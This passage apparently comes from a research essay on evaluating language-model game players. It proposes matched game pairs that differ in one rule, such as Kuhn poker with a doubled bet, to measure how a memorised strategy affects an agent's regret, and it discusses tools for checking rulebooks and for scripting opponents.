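The two methods can be combined. Świechowski and colleagues call for families of games with adjustable settings, so that researchers can vary one source of difficulty at a time. A generator could produce such games in pairs that differ in only one rule, and the experimenter could make the same change to a famous game.

Kuhn poker would suit this, since it belongs to the family that GENSTRAT draws from. In the simplified version described earlier, a bet is one chip and a balanced player calls with the queen one time in three. If a bet is two chips, the player should never call with the queen. A player who keeps the old strategy then loses 0.111 chips per hand to an opponent who never bluffs, while one who adjusts loses nothing.

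The experimenter would proceed as follows:

1. Double the bet in Kuhn poker and in a set of generated betting games, and update each rulebook to match.
2. Solve both versions of every game. Keep the pairs in which the best response changes, and use some of the others as controls.
3. Have the model play both versions against the same fixed opponents, and measure its regret as a share of the stakes.
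4. Compare the two increases in regret:

effect of familiarity = increase in the famous game − average increase in the generated games

Suppose regret rises by 8 percentage points in Kuhn poker and by 3 in the generated games. The 3 points estimate how much harder the larger bet makes a game for a player with no memorised strategy. The other 5 points suggest that knowledge of ordinary Kuhn poker hurt the agent's play. The generated pairs control for difficulty, as simplified rules do in the Atari tests. The estimate assumes that doubling the bet adds about the same difficulty to both kinds of game, so the experimenter should repeat the comparison with several famous games and rule changes.

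Researchers can test agents that learn as they play on two generated versions of a game, A and B, without needing a famous game. One group of agents practises A and another practises B, and then both play B. The difficulty of B is the same for both groups, so it can't explain a difference in their performance. Repeating the test with A and B swapped would show whether the result depends on which version came first.

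Much of the software needed for this already exists. Shadarevian and colleagues introduced single rule changes into ten of their games to test an automatic check. In this check, a language model rebuilds a game from its rulebook and the software compares the result with the original. The changes included removing a legal move and charging a cost one step late. The check caught 66 of the 68 changes that affected play and flagged none of those that didn't. They did not use the altered games to test players, but the same check could confirm that both rulebooks in a matched pair are accurate.

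They also had language models write complete strategies as programs, which could serve as the fixed opponents. On five solved games, they scored each model's responses from 0 for the worst possible to 1 for the best. GPT-5.4 scored 1.02, which is perfect play within the margin of error, when it could read the opponent's program, and 0.81 when it could not. Showing the program in both versions of a game would separate a failure to adjust to the changed rule from a failure to predict the opponent's moves.

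The main obstacle is the size of the game. Games small enough to solve are often ones the strongest models already play almost perfectly, so a difference between two versions is hard to detect. In larger games, the experimenter would again have to accept a lower bound on regret.
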